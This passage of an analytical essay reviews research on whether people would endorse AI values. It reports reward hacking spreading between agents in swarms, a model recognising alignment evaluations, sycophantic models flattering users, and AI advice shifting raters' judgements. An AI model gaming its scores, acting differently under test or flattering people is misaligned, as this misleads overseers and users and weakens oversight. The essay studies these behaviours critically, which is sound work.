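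On reflection, people are unlikely to endorse a habit of avoiding painful truths, even though most enjoy praise. Few would want a doctor who had learned to avoid patients who were due bad news, and patients who knew of this habit would trust the doctor's reassurance less.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers usually select models one at a time, but companies now run them in large groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (November 2026) studied whether agents learn from each other to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

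Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Boudry and Friederich point out that features pass sideways between AI systems, which weakens ordinary natural selection. But sideways copying can also weaken the breeder's control, which matters for the argument about domestication. A fox that bites can't teach foxes in other cages to bite before the breeder removes it, but an agent's cheat may have spread to other agents by the time anyone rejects it. Testing agents separately would also miss the problem, because most of Vaid's agents were honest on their own.

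Tests are also less reliable if the model can recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

### How people rate AI moral advice

Several studies have asked people what they think of AI moral judgement. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 US adults pairs of short passages explaining whether an action was wrong. Undergraduates had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The participants, who hadn't been told this, rated GPT-4's passages higher on nearly every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written some of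 the passages, they correctly identified which ones more often than chance, possibly because GPT-4's were better.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 501 Americans rated a GPT model's moral explanations above those of a representative sample of Americans. In the second, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist* column in The New York Times.

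These results show that language models can write moral advice that people like, but not that people endorse the models' values. A scent-lover that had read every advice column ever published could give a reader kind, good advice about making peace with her sister while caring about nothing except scents. The raters would be right to like the advice, but they would learn almost nothing from it about how the scent-lover would act if it controlled a continent.

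Raters may also respond to qualities that have little to do with morality, such as fluency, patience and thoroughness. RLHF has trained models to have these qualities, while a newspaper columnist has limited space and no reason to please every reader. Reflective endorsement would require people to learn how the model came to give such answers and what it does when it acts on them. Participants in the two studies did not learn what happened to anyone who took the advice.

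The studies are better evidence for a modest kind of acceptance. Someone choosing between a chatbot's advice and a friend's might reasonably prefer the chatbot's. They can easily reverse that choice by ignoring the advice or asking someone else later, whereas Christiano's main worry about handing over control is that people couldn't change their minds afterwards.

### When selection changes the judges

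AI advice can change the opinions of the people who rate it, whereas the fox breeders' standard of tameness stayed much the same however the foxes behaved. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked 767 Americans whether it would be right to sacrifice one life to save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. Their answers tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have answered the same way without the advice.

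Flattery can similarly affect how people see their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic model made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

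Approval could therefore rise without the model improving. Suppose 60% of users prefer flattering answers, and each year a tenth of those who prefer frank ones get used to flattery and come to prefer it. After ten years, 86% of users would prefer flattery. The company's surveys would show satisfaction rising every year, even though the model had not changed. If the company also trained new models on users' ratings, those models would flatter more, and users might come to prefer flattery faster.

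An AI system can change what its human judges approve of without corrupting their judgement, as a good teacher does with students. Coherent extrapolated volition also relies on people's judgements improving as they learn. Whether a change is a corruption depends on whether people would still accept it once they understood how it came about. People have reason to go back to their old opinion if they learn that a chatbot won them over by agreeing with them for a year, but not if they learn that it persuaded them with a good argument.

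To protect raters' judgement from the model's influence, engineers could ask people what they want from an AI adviser before they use one, then compare those answers with the ratings they give later. Engineers could also collect ratings from people who have never used the model. Neither method would be enough if nearly everyone had grown up with similar models, and more than a billion people already use AI.

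### Whether people would accept an AI successor

No published survey appears to ask people whether they would accept an AI successor whose values had evolved. The closest evidence concerns AI in general. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports surveys of a total of 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them, but 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

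Many people thus seem willing to treat such minds well but would prefer that nobody made them. This suggests that most Americans would reject a successor if the alternative were to carry on as before. It doesn't show what they would say if the alternative were a 10% risk of extinction, as in Christiano's test, or whether they would prefer an AI with evolved values to one that had learned to please them. A survey on these questions would have to state the alternative and describe what the successor wants.
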